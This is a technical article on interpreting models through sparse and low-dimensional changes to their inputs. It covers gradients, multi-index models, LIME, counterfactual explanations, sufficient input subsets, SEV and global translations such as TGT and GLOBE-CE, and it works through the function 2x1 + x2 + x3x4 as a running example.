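# Sparse and low-dimensional directions in input space for interpreting model behaviour

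## Directions in input space and the reasons for restricting them

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained model gives the outputs it does. Many of its methods change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Nobody can inspect every possible change to a large input. For a picture 224 pixels square, for example, an image classifier takes about 150,000 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and these can be changed together in any combination. Most methods therefore consider only restricted changes. A sparse change alters only a few of the numbers. A low-dimensional change may alter all of them at once, but only in combinations of a few fixed patterns.

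### Directions, steps and gradients

The model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one number, such as a price, a risk score or the probability of a class. The input space is the set of all such lists. A direction is a vector v = (v₁, …, v_d) that sets how much each input changes relative to the others. A step of size t in this direction changes the input from x to x + tv. If v has length 1 (its squared entries add up to 1), t is the distance travelled. That distance depends on the units. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) note in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* that one more kilogram of body weight is a step of 1 if the data are in kilograms and 1,000 if they are in grams. Some methods choose the direction and step size separately. *GLOBE-CE* (2023), for example, assigns one direction to a whole group of inputs and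 then works out a step size for each member.

The gradient at x is the vector of the output's rates of change with respect to each coordinate of the input. Its dot product with a unit vector v is the directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the input starts to move from x along v. This rate is largest when v points along the gradient and zero when v is perpendicular to it.

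A function small enough to check by hand makes this concrete:

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄

The function f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ has gradient (2, 1, x₄, x₃). At the origin, the gradient is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the output is 0. Suppose we want to raise the output to 4.

| Move from the origin | Inputs changed | Length of step | Rise the gradient predicts | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
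| x₁ to 1.6 and x₂ to 0.8, along (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.79 | 4 | 4 |
| x₃ to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ and x₄ both to 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 4 |

The shortest change that reaches the target has length 1.79, and changing x₁ alone requires a step only 12% longer. Changing x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect, but changing both does. This is an interaction, an effect of several inputs together that is not the sum of their separate effects, and the gradient at the origin does not reflect it. For a larger target, changing x₃ and x₄ can require a shorter step than following the gradient. Raising f by 12 takes a step of 5.37 along (2, 1, 0, 0), but only 4.90 if x₃ and x₄ increase equally.

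Taylor's theorem explains the gap between prediction and result. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (Fornasier, Schnass and Vybiral, 2010) uses a form in which the change in output divided by the step size equals the directional derivative plus a remainder. The remainder is half the step size times the curvature of f along v at some point along the step, so it goes to zero as the step shrinks. For the joint move of x₃ and x₄, the directional derivative is zero, so the remainder is the whole effect.

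A derivative can badly mispredict how much the output changes over a finite step. Scholbeck and colleagues draw a curve where extending the tangent at 0.5 by one unit gives an error almost as large as the actual change in output. Decision trees are a worse case because their output is flat between jumps, so the derivative is zero at nearly every input, whatever the tree has learned. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend reporting the forward difference, f(x + tv) − f(x), instead of derivatives, because it is exact for the step in question.

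An exact difference doesn't show how the model's output changes between the endpoints. Scholbeck and colleagues propose a non-linearity measure, also available in the R package described in *fmeffects* (2023), that compares the output along the path with a straight line between the endpoints. A value of 1 means the line fits perfectly, and a value below 0 means the path's average output would fit better than the line. For the function above, any change to x₁ and x₂ alone gives a value of 1, and moving both x₃ and x₄ from 0 to 2 gives 0.625.

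Longer steps can also land on an off-distribution input, one unlike the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict y from x, where y was x² plus noise and x ran from −5 to 5. One-unit steps that started above 4 ended outside the training range and gave erratic effects, which they advise against interpreting.

### Few inputs, or few combinations of inputs

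A direction is sparse when only a few of its entries are nonzero. The inputs corresponding to those entries are its support. A low-dimensional subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. These directions may each involve every input.

For a single direction, sparsity and membership in a given low-dimensional subspace do not imply each other. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) spans a one-dimensional subspace, but a step along it changes all four inputs. A step along the x₁ axis changes only one input, but the axis does not lie in that subspace. Allowing only one-input changes also does not confine the search to a small subspace, because the d axes together span the entire input space.

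The same two ideas apply to whole functions. A sparse function depends on only a few of its coordinates. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) defines a multi-index model as one whose expected output has the form g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows and r is usually far smaller than d. Each row of L computes one weighted sum of the inputs, and g, the link function, turns the r sums into the output. Statisticians call the span of the rows the index space. When r = 1, the model is a single-index model. Any function fits this form if L has enough rows, so r is defined as the smallest number of rows that works.

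For functions, unlike for single directions, sparsity implies low dimensionality, but the converse fails. *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions* (2017) points out that dependence on a few variables is the special case in which every row of L selects one coordinate. The function x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d, however, depends on a single linear combination that includes every input. De, Mossel and Neeman (2018), in *Is your function low-dimensional?*, prefer the broader definition, dependence on a few linear combinations, because in many statistical and machine-learning models nobody knows in advance which coordinates are the right ones. Fornasier and colleagues similarly criticize functions of few variables as "very coordinate biased".

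The link function can be quite complicated. *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (2024) includes examples such as two-layer neural networks, polynomials with product terms, and sparse parities, which multiply the signs of a few numbers together. The four-variable function can therefore contain the product x₃x₄ and still be a multi-index model. It has r = 3 because it depends on 2x₁ + x₂, x₃ and x₄. It isn't sparse, since all four inputs matter. The only direction that never affects the output is (1, −2, 0, 0), so raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 2 leaves the output unchanged from any starting point.

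By the chain rule, the gradient of a multi-index function at every x is a linear combination of the rows of L, so all the gradients lie in the index space. It may therefore be possible to recover that space from gradients at enough points. The usual tool is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix found by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging the results.

### Why restrict the directions

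Four reasons for restricting directions recur in the literature. People can read only a few numbers, limited data cannot determine many directions, a restricted search takes less computation, and many learned functions may have sparse or low-dimensional structure. Evidence could overturn any of these claims. The first concerns the reader and holds for any model. The other three depend on the model, because a restricted search is guaranteed to save data and computation only where the assumed structure exists, at least approximately.

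Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users cannot reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. The paper introduced LIME, a method that fits a short weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one input, using at most K words or image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle, but used a constant (ten patches in their image example) and left other values to future work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and treat five to seven features as the upper limit for an explanation. Miller was not studying explanations of models,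 and user studies are needed to find out whether shorter ones help.

Readability is a reason to prefer sparse directions, but hardly a reason to restrict directions to a low-dimensional subspace. A direction with a thousand non-zero weights is just as hard to read when it lies in a two-dimensional subspace, unless someone can name what the direction does.

A model that uses many features can still have a short explanation for a single decision. Sun and colleagues describe an applicant whom a bank refuses a large loan because they have no credit history. The model weighs employment, bank accounts and much else, but for this person one change reverses the decision. Sun and colleagues count how many features must be set to a typical reference value to flip a given decision, and report that the count is low for most common types of model, including complicated ones. However, Ribeiro and colleagues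 concede that a faithful sparse linear explanation may not exist where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input in question. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts what the model does when the input changes.

Limited data is one reason to restrict the directions a function can depend on. Fornasier and colleagues cite a result of Novak and Woźniakowski that approximating every smooth function of d variables whose derivatives are all bounded by 1, to any useful accuracy, takes at least 2^(d/2) evaluations (for even d). At d = 100 that is about 10¹⁵. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (Parkinson, Ongie and Willett, 2023) compares the best achievable rates at which the mean squared error falls as the number of samples n grows. The error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for a general function, where s measures smoothness,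 and as n^(−2s/(2s+r)) for a multi-index model, which depends on only r directions. With s = 2, d = 20 and r = 2, halving the error takes 64 times as much data for the general function and about 2.8 times as much for the multi-index model.

Bruna and Hsu give the number of samples needed to locate an r-dimensional index space to within an error ε as roughly dr/ε², where d is the number of inputs, leaving aside computing time. Sparsity reduces this number considerably further. For a single direction with s non-zero entries, Gaussian inputs and a link function whose average slope is not zero, it grows as s·log(2d/s) instead of d. With a thousand inputs, five of them relevant, that is about 30 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

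Low-dimensional structure is not enough by itself to make a function recoverable from a small number of evaluations. Fornasier and colleagues construct a single-index function that is zero except where the input lies close to its one hidden direction. In high dimensions, that direction could be any of exponentially many well-separated ones, so a method that evaluates the function at fewer points will probably get only zeros. Their guarantees therefore also require that the gradients, averaged over the sphere, not be too small in any of the relevant directions.

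According to Ghosh, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory*, building a full gradient from directional derivatives takes one derivative for each of the n inputs, but a good estimate takes on the order of s·log n derivatives if the function depends on only s of those inputs.

The last of the four reasons, and the least settled, is the belief that learned functions really do have this structure. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a "conjectured phenomenon" that some natural tasks with high-dimensional inputs have a hidden low-dimensional structure, and offers this as a partial explanation of why deep learning needs so little data. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) describes networks trained by gradient descent as able to adapt to such structure, and *Mechanism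 of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that they do so by giving more weight to the features that most influence the output. Both papers leave open how many real tasks have the structure. *Approximation of Generalized Ridge Functions in High Dimensions* warns that the assumption "can be very restrictive". In its example of predicting fire risk, the combinations of measurements that yield equal risk are unlikely to lie on one flat surface, because topography and vegetation also matter.

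De and colleagues show that the question can be answered in principle for functions with two possible outputs and Gaussian inputs. Their test distinguishes functions of k linear combinations of the inputs from functions that are far from any of that form. The number of evaluations it needs does not grow with d, but does grow with the size of the boundary between the two outputs. Without a limit on that size, no finite number of evaluations is enough, even with two inputs and k = 1.

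Even if a model depends on only a few directions, that structure may come from how the model was trained rather than from the process that generated the data. Parkinson and colleagues studied networks with several linear layers before one non-linear layer, trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty favours functions that vary little outside a low-dimensional subspace, and this effect strengthens as linear layers are added. Their theorems hold whether or not the process that generated the data has any such structure. An analyst who finds three dominant directions in such a network has learned how the network behaves, but would need separate evidence to claim that the loan market or the disease has only three.

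## Changing only a few inputs

Several methods look for the few inputs that a single prediction depends on. They test for different kinds of dependence, so two methods can identify different inputs and both be correct.

### A short weighted sum around one input

LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is the best known of these methods. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

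LIME first describes the input as a row of on/off switches. For a text, each switch stands for a word, and for an image it stands for a patch of similar pixels. The method turns off random sets of switches, runs the model on each altered input and records the output. It gives each altered input a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, then fits a surrogate model g, usually a weighted sum of the switches, to the recorded outputs. The objective is

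ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is an altered input, z′ is its row of switches, D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) limits the complexity of g. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero when g has at most K non-zero weights and to infinity otherwise. Nobody can solve the resulting problem exactly at realistic sizes, so they choose K switches with the lasso (a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights) and then refit their weights by least squares.

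K sets how many inputs the reader sees, but the objective doesn't determine its value. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that papers commonly used an explanation's size as a stand-in for its complexity, and that none had measured how long people take to understand one.

The width σ sets how much each altered input counts in the fit, so it can change the fitted weights. Take f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ at the input (1.5, 1, 2, 2), where the output is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, and let turning off a switch set its input to 0. In the kernel that Knab and colleagues give as standard, the squared distance is the number of switches turned off. If the fit includes a constant term and all 16 combinations of switches, the four fitted weights are 3, 1, 4p and 4p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). As σ grows from very small to very large, p falls from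 near 1 to near ½, so the last two weights fall from near 4 to near 2.

At σ = 0.5, x₃ and x₄ have weights of 3.93 each, so an explanation limited to two inputs shows x₃ and x₄. At σ = 2, their weights are 2.25, so x₁ ranks first and the explanation can include only one of x₃ and x₄. The ranking changes at about σ = 0.95. Both results are calculated correctly. The weights fall because, in the wider neighbourhood, x₄ is often already off when x₃ goes off, and then x₃ makes no difference.

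Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important inputs they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and restricted each model to at most ten words per review. With K = 10, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. The test favoured LIME because K matched the true maximum, which an analyst wouldn't know for an unfamiliar model.

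Even so, a short list of words can expose a bad model. One classifier in the same paper separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

### The cheapest change to the output

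LIME's weights describe how the model behaves in a neighbourhood. Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation answers that with a changed input that gives a different prediction, and the usual way to find one is to choose the change δ that minimises

loss(f(x + δ), target) + λ · ‖δ‖

The loss is small when the model gives the wanted output. The second term penalizes the size of the change, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If λ is too large, the total is lowest when nothing changes.

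The smallest change that reaches a target output depends on how size is measured. The L0 penalty counts the inputs that change, the L1 penalty adds up the absolute changes, and the L2 penalty is the ordinary length of the step. For example, the function f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ has output 0 and gradient (2, 1, 0, 3) at the input (0, 0, 3, 0). Suppose the target output is 4.

| Penalty | Cheapest change that adds 4 | Inputs changed |
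|---|---|---|
| L0 | x₁ by 2, x₂ by 4 or x₄ by 1.33 (a tie) | 1 |
| L1 | x₄ by 1.33 | 1 |
| L2 | x₁ by 0.52, x₂ by 0.26, x₃ by 0.22 and x₄ by 0.84 | 4 |

The L1 penalty increases by the same amount for a unit of change to any input. Near this point, a unit increase in x₄ adds 3 to the output, compared with 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so changing only x₄ raises the output most for a given penalty. More generally, if g is the gradient, a change δ can raise the linear approximation to f by at most max|gᵢ| · ‖δ‖₁, and changing only the input with the largest |gᵢ| reaches that limit. The L2 penalty squares each change before adding, so the first small change to an input adds almost nothing to the penalty, while each further change to the same input adds more. The optimum therefore spreads the change over every input that can raise the output.

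L1 doesn't always pick a single input. If x₄ could rise by no more than 1, the L1 answer would also raise x₁ by half a unit to compensate. The L1 answer also depends on units. Measuring x₁ in units twice as large doubles its gradient to 4, and the L1 answer then changes x₁ instead of x₄. L0 doesn't depend on units, but as the tie in the table shows, it needs a second criterion to choose between changes that alter the same number of inputs.

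Sun and colleagues report that most research on counterfactual explanations minimises an L1 or L2 distance, some other measure, or a combination of these. They knew of only one earlier paper that used L0. They also observe that the shortest path across a decision boundary generally changes many variables, as in the last row of the table.

A sparse answer of this kind is local. At the origin, the smallest L1 change that adds 4 to the output is to raise x₁ by 2. At (0, 0, 3, 0), it is to raise x₄ by 4/3. Raising x₄ is not a general rule for increasing the output, because it has no effect where x₃ is zero, as at the origin, and lowers the output where x₃ is negative. Finding one direction that works for a whole group of inputs is harder.

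### Enough to keep the decision

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) studies which inputs are enough on their own to preserve a model's decision. Here, the model makes a decision whenever its output f(x) is at least some threshold τ. A sufficient input subset is a set of inputs that keeps the output at or above τ when all other inputs are masked, but no longer does so if any of its members is masked too. Masking replaces an input with an uninformative value, usually its average in the data.

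Checking every subset is out of the question for large inputs, so Carter and colleagues use backward selection:

1. Start from the full input and mask whichever input lowers the output least. Repeat until everything is masked, and record the order.
2. Unmask inputs in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ again. The unmasked inputs form a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining inputs for another one. Stop when the remaining inputs no longer support the decision.

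The full sweep in the first step matters because the output can fall below the threshold and then recover as more inputs are removed. This happened with one handwritten digit, where stopping at the first dip would have returned a needlessly large subset. The procedure guarantees that removing any single input from a subset drops the output below the threshold, but a smaller subset may still exist. Finding k subsets among p inputs takes on the order of p²k runs of the model, and one sweep of a 784-pixel picture takes about 300,000.

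Working backwards also catches interactions that a forward search misses. For the same input (1.5, 1, 2, 2), with a threshold of 4 and a mask of 0, backward selection masks x₂ first (the output falls from 8 to 7), then x₁ (to 4), and leaves x₃ and x₄ until last. Those two still meet the threshold, so {x₃, x₄} is sufficient. A second pass finds {x₁, x₂}, which also gives 4. When every input is masked, restoring x₃ alone or x₄ alone doesn't raise the output, so a forward search that starts there has no basis for adding either.

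The inputs that are enough to keep a decision can differ from those that are enough to change it. In the same example, x₁ and x₂ are enough to keep the decision, and so are x₃ and x₄. Masking either pair changes nothing, because the other pair still gives 4. To bring the output below 4, one has to mask an input from each pair, for instance x₁ and x₃.

Carter and colleagues prefer sufficient subsets. They argue that searching for a small set of inputs whose removal flips the decision can produce adversarial artefacts, which are hard-to-interpret changes that exploit quirks of the model. They also point out that the effect of removing such a set still depends on the inputs outside it, whereas a sufficient subset supports the decision on its own. These are good reasons to use sufficient subsets to identify what evidence the model accepted, but they don't help an applicant who wants a different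 outcome.

Carter and colleagues tried the method on text, DNA and images. For text, they trained a recurrent neural network to predict the aroma rating from beer reviews, and looked at reviews with predicted ratings of at least 0.85 (strongly positive) or at most 0.45 (strongly negative). The median sufficient subset contained 3.9% of the words. When they instead added words in LIME's order of importance until the decision held, the median was 7.2% and the maximum was 84%. Integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline input, gave a median of 7.7% and a maximum of 90%. The comparison favours Carter and colleagues' method because it searches directly for sufficient subsets, while the other two rank inputs for a different purpose. Still, it shows that a list of the most important words may not contain enough to reproduce the decision.

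Human annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some reviews. Those sentences alone were often not enough to preserve the network's prediction, so the network was frequently using other parts of the text.

The DNA test comes closer to an independent check. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each recording which 101-base sequences a particular protein binds to, and trained a separate convolutional network on each. They compared the sufficient subsets with binding patterns from JASPAR, a database of known motifs. The subsets matched the known patterns more closely than the other methods' explanations did (all p ≤ 10⁻⁵). Treating a closer match as a better explanation assumes that the networks had learned the real motifs. Carter and colleagues argue that they must have, because they predict binding so accurately, but a network can be accurate for other reasons.

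On handwritten digits, the method revealed a difference between two networks with similar accuracy. A convolutional network scored 99.1% on the test set, and a simpler fully connected one scored 98.3%. The convolutional network's sufficient subsets for the digit 4 were mostly short continuous strokes, while the other network's were pixels scattered across the whole digit. A subset that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other. Carter and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network would more easily mistake other handwritten characters for a 4 if they shared a stroke with it.

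### Sparse decisions from models that are not sparse

Sun and colleagues call their count of decisive features the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), and it has one version for changing a decision and one for keeping it. Both versions compare a case that the model classifies as positive with a reference that it must classify as negative. The reference consists of the average or most common value of each feature. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features that flip the decision when reset to their reference values. SEV⁺ is the smallest number that make the reference positive when copied into it from the case. SEV⁺ is therefore the size of the smallest sufficient subset, with the reference as the mask, and SEV⁻ is the size of the smallest counterfactual change if features can change only to their reference values.

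Sun and colleagues computed both for ordinary models on six datasets, averaging over test cases with positive predictions. The ranges below cover two logistic regressions, a neural network and boosted decision trees. For Diabetes, they cover only the regressions.

| Dataset and prediction | Features | Average SEV⁺ | Average SEV⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 1.01–1.12 | 1.13–1.53 |
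| Adult (income) | 14 | 1.96–2.97 | 1.13–1.21 |
| MIMIC-III (death in hospital) | 14 | 4.27–5.26 | 1.14–1.21 |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 20 | 1.00–1.10 | 1.29–1.74 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 23 | 1.00–1.28 | 2.46–3.58 |
| Diabetes (readmission) | 33 | 1.00 | 1.49–1.53 |

Most of these numbers are small, and none exceeds the five to seven features that Sun and colleagues treat as a reader's limit. But the two counts can differ. On MIMIC-III, making a typical patient look likely to die requires changing more than four features, while changing one is usually enough to reverse the prediction for a patient the model has flagged. The pattern is reversed on FICO.

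The position of the threshold can produce this divergence. For the input (1.5, 1, 2, 2), with the origin as reference and a threshold of 4, SEV⁺ and SEV⁻ are both 2. With a threshold of 5, SEV⁺ is 3 and SEV⁻ is 1, because resetting x₃ alone brings the output below the threshold. A similar effect may explain the divergence on MIMIC-III, if the models predict death for few patients and most of those patients are only just over the threshold.

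Making the model sparse helped only a little. On the Adult data, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty had 88% of its coefficients at zero and an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. One with an L2 penalty kept almost every coefficient and averaged 2.30. Sun and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalises cases where no single feature is enough. The resulting regressions had no zero coefficients and an average SEV⁺ of 1.00.

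The paper describes the loss of accuracy from training for a lower SEV⁻ as negligible, which is fair for Adult, but its results show larger losses on FICO and Diabetes. On FICO, the neural network's average SEV⁻ fell from 2.83 to 1.52 and its test accuracy fell from 72% to 67%. On Diabetes, the accuracy of the regressions fell from 62% to 56%.

SEV also shows that the smallest set of inputs that changes a decision may not consist of the most important ones. Sun and colleagues ranked features by their LIME weights and reset them to the reference in that order until the prediction changed. For boosted trees on COMPAS, they had to reset about half of the seven features on average. Ranking by SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values from game theory, required no fewer resets.

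They also compared SEV⁻ with DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals for each case. For one person who the model predicted would reoffend, DiCE raised the number of juvenile crimes from 1 to 5, which lowered the predicted risk, while SEV⁻ reduced prior crimes from 2 to 1. Each explanation changes one feature. Sun and colleagues call the DiCE explanation nonsensical, and as advice it is. But it correctly shows that the model gives that person a lower risk with more juvenile crimes, which anyone auditing the model would want to know. Because SEV⁻ moves only towards typical values, its explanations are more sensible but less likely to uncover faults of this sort.

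Some features cannot change. When Sun and colleagues ruled out changes to age and gender on COMPAS, 34% of a linear model's positive decisions had no explanation of this type, because resetting every other feature still left the prediction positive. Retraining reduced that share to about 3% and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%.

### Explanations that change from run to run

The most common objection to LIME is that it can give different explanations for the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced part of the uncertainty to the sampling of altered inputs. *Green LIME* (2025) also attributes the differences to sampling, because each run draws new samples and so fits the surrogate to different data.

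Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples little weight. But a sample with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the fit, and *Green LIME* notes that many of the inputs LIME evaluates may carry no information about the neighbourhood in question. With a narrow neighbourhood, the fit can depend on a handful of samples out of thousands.

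Researchers measure how much an explanation varies by repeating the run. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation between the importance scores from every pair of runs, with all settings held fixed. The correlation covers the whole ranking, but a sparse explanation shows only the top K inputs. A small change in the ranking around position K can therefore replace an input in the explanation while barely affecting the correlation.

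Such replacements are likely when features have nearly equal scores. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), simulations with five and ten features showed that explanations were generally more stable when the features' scores were further apart. In the worked example, x₁, x₃ and x₄ have nearly equal weights when σ is close to 0.95, so which two a reader sees depends on the random sample.

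The stability of an explanation depends on the model as well as the explainer. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored LIME's stability with an index that gives the most weight to changes among the top-ranked features. Explanations were most stable for random forests, which scored 0.83 on a telecoms dataset, 0.79 on German Credit and 0.75 on staff attrition, and least stable for LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. LIME scored lower than SHAP throughout. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME on synthetic data, and in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* SHAP was perfectly stable on two datasets because its scores hardly varied between runs. However, perfect stability is not evidence of faithfulness, since a method that always named the first three columns of the table would also be perfectly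 stable.

One response is to choose better samples. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes DLIME, which replaces random perturbation with clustering, as well as US-LIME and ALIME, which improve stability and local fidelity over conventional baselines. *Green LIME* uses methods from the statistical design of experiments to choose which points to evaluate. Drawing more samples also helps but requires more runs of the model. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but only hides the variation. Knab and colleagues warn that these aims conflict, and that a reader who sees an explanation change cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is responsible.

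Better sampling doesn't remove the dependence on settings. In the LIME example, the two widths gave different top inputs even though every combination of switches was included, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that the width is particularly hard to tune when there are many inputs, and that LIME was poor at detecting the locally important variables of a piecewise model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists the need to choose K as a drawback, because its method of comparing explanations requires all the features.

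Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs. A poor fit is a clear warning, so this is worth reporting, but it is less useful for choosing the width. In the worked example, with all four inputs in the surrogate, the weighted fit accounts for 99% of the variance at σ = 0.5 and 84% at σ = 2. The fit is better at the narrower width because the cases that reveal the interaction, where both x₃ and x₄ are off, get little weight. A better approach is to compute the explanation at several widths and report which inputs persist.

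Methods that search for subsets of inputs avoid random sampling if their mask is fixed, which is partly why Carter and colleagues chose average values over random replacements. The results still depend on the mask and the threshold. Predictions changed more when Carter and colleagues masked words with zeros instead of averages, which suggests that the network treated the zeros as information. Sun and colleagues also let the user choose the reference, and see this as a way to fit the analysis to the problem.

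Some disagreement would remain even with perfect sampling and agreed settings. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* argues that when a prediction receives different explanations, "only one can be the true rationale". The worked example is a counterexample, because with a threshold of 4, four different pairs of inputs each reverse the decision at (1.5, 1, 2, 2) when reset to zero, and all four explanations are exactly true of the function. Sun and colleagues can list such alternatives for a case, and for one person in the COMPAS data they give two, fewer prior crimes or no juvenile misdemeanours. If a program prints only one of them, the reader may assume that the other inputs didn't matter.

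## One direction for a whole group of inputs

A global counterfactual explanation is a single change meant to alter a model's predictions for many inputs. A bank could use one to see what most refused applicants have in common, or to check whether women need larger changes than men to get a loan. The simplest kind is a translation, which adds the same vector to every input in the group. Its coverage is the share of inputs in the group whose predictions change as desired.

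### Sparse differences between clusters

Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, present what they believe is the first work on explanations of this kind. Their main example comes from biology. Researchers measure the activity of many genes in each cell, train a model r that places the cells on a two-dimensional map, and see clusters that often correspond to cell types. They then want to know which genes distinguish one cluster from another. Plumb and colleagues look for a vector δ that, added to the cells of cluster A, makes r place them in cluster B. They minimise

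loss(δ) = ‖r(x̄_A + δ) − r̄_B‖² + λ‖δ‖₁

where x̄_A is the average input in cluster A and r̄_B is the average map position of cluster B. If r is linear, so that r(x) = Mx, any δ with Mδ = r̄_B − r̄_A makes the first term zero. The map has fewer dimensions than the input, so infinitely many vectors do this, and the L1 penalty favours a sparse one. Recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than unknowns is the problem of compressed sensing. When r is not linear, Plumb and colleagues minimise the same loss by gradient descent.

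With several clusters, the steps between them should be consistent. The step from A to B should be the reverse of the step from B to A, and the steps from A to B and from B to C should add up to the step from A to C. Solving each pair separately guarantees neither property. Plumb and colleagues' algorithm, Transitive Global Translations (TGT), therefore picks one cluster as a reference and stores one vector δᵢ from the reference to each other cluster i. The step from cluster i to cluster j is always δⱼ − δᵢ, so nine vectors determine the steps between all 45 pairs of ten clusters. Training repeatedly draws a random pair, computes the gradient of the loss for δⱼ − δᵢ and splits the correction between the two vectors.

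The penalty does not fix the number of non-zero entries, so for their tests Plumb and colleagues keep the k largest entries of each step in absolute value and set the rest to zero. This can make the steps inconsistent. For example, if the step from A to B is (3, 1) and the step from B to C is (−2.5, 1), the step from A to C is (0.5, 2). Keeping one entry of each gives (3, 0), (−2.5, 0) and (0, 2), but the first two now sum to (0.5, 0).

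Plumb and colleagues score a step by the share of cluster A that lands near some member of cluster B. They call this correctness, and it is their closest measure to coverage as defined above. Their own "coverage" is the share of cluster B that has a shifted point from A nearby. A step can do well on one score and badly on the other, because a translation moves a cluster without changing its spread.

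The baseline was the difference between the two cluster means, also cut to k entries. TGT did at least as well and usually better. On a dataset of iris flowers, changing one measurement worked almost as well as changing all four. The steps needed about three features for heart disease and five for Boston house prices. On the gene data, a TGT step with 250 genes moved cells from one cluster into another, which the baseline usually failed to do with the same number of genes. However, 250 genes are still far more than anyone can take in at once.

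Plumb and colleagues tested TGT on synthetic data where the correct answer was known. Two variables, x₁ and x₂, defined four groups, x₃ was noise, and x₄ was a copy of x₁ with a little noise added. For one pair of groups, the difference in means was −1.02 for x₁ and −1.03 for x₄, while TGT changed x₁ by −1.09 and left x₄ unchanged. The two steps explained the model equally well. TGT's objective does not distinguish a cause from its copy, so Plumb and colleagues' conclusion that TGT identified the causal structure is too strong. If the model had relied more on x₄, the penalty would have favoured changing x₄ instead.

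Plumb and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. They copied one cluster, shifted a few of its features by known amounts and added the copy to the data. TGT identified which features they had shifted and roughly how far, both before and after they retrained r.

Steps between clusters describe how the groups differ, but some are useless as advice. In the heart disease data, the main difference between a moderate-risk and a high-risk cluster was sex. These steps also don't show the smallest change that would flip a person's prediction, because they are meant to reach the middle of the target group.

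### A shared direction with individual step sizes

*GLOBE-CE*, by Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, addresses that second problem. Earlier methods applied the same change to every input in the group, so reaching the whole group required a step long enough for the input furthest from the boundary. *GLOBE-CE* keeps the direction δ fixed but varies the step size, so input xⱼ becomes xⱼ + kⱼδ, where kⱼ is the smallest multiplier that changes its prediction.

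The function f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ shows the difference. Suppose an output of at least 4 is favourable, a unit change in any coordinate has a penalty of 1, and four inputs have outputs below 4.

| Input | Output | Increase in x₁ needed | Cheapest change to one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | x₁ by 2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | x₁ by 1 |
| (0, 3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.5 | x₁ by 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 2 | x₄ by 1.33 |

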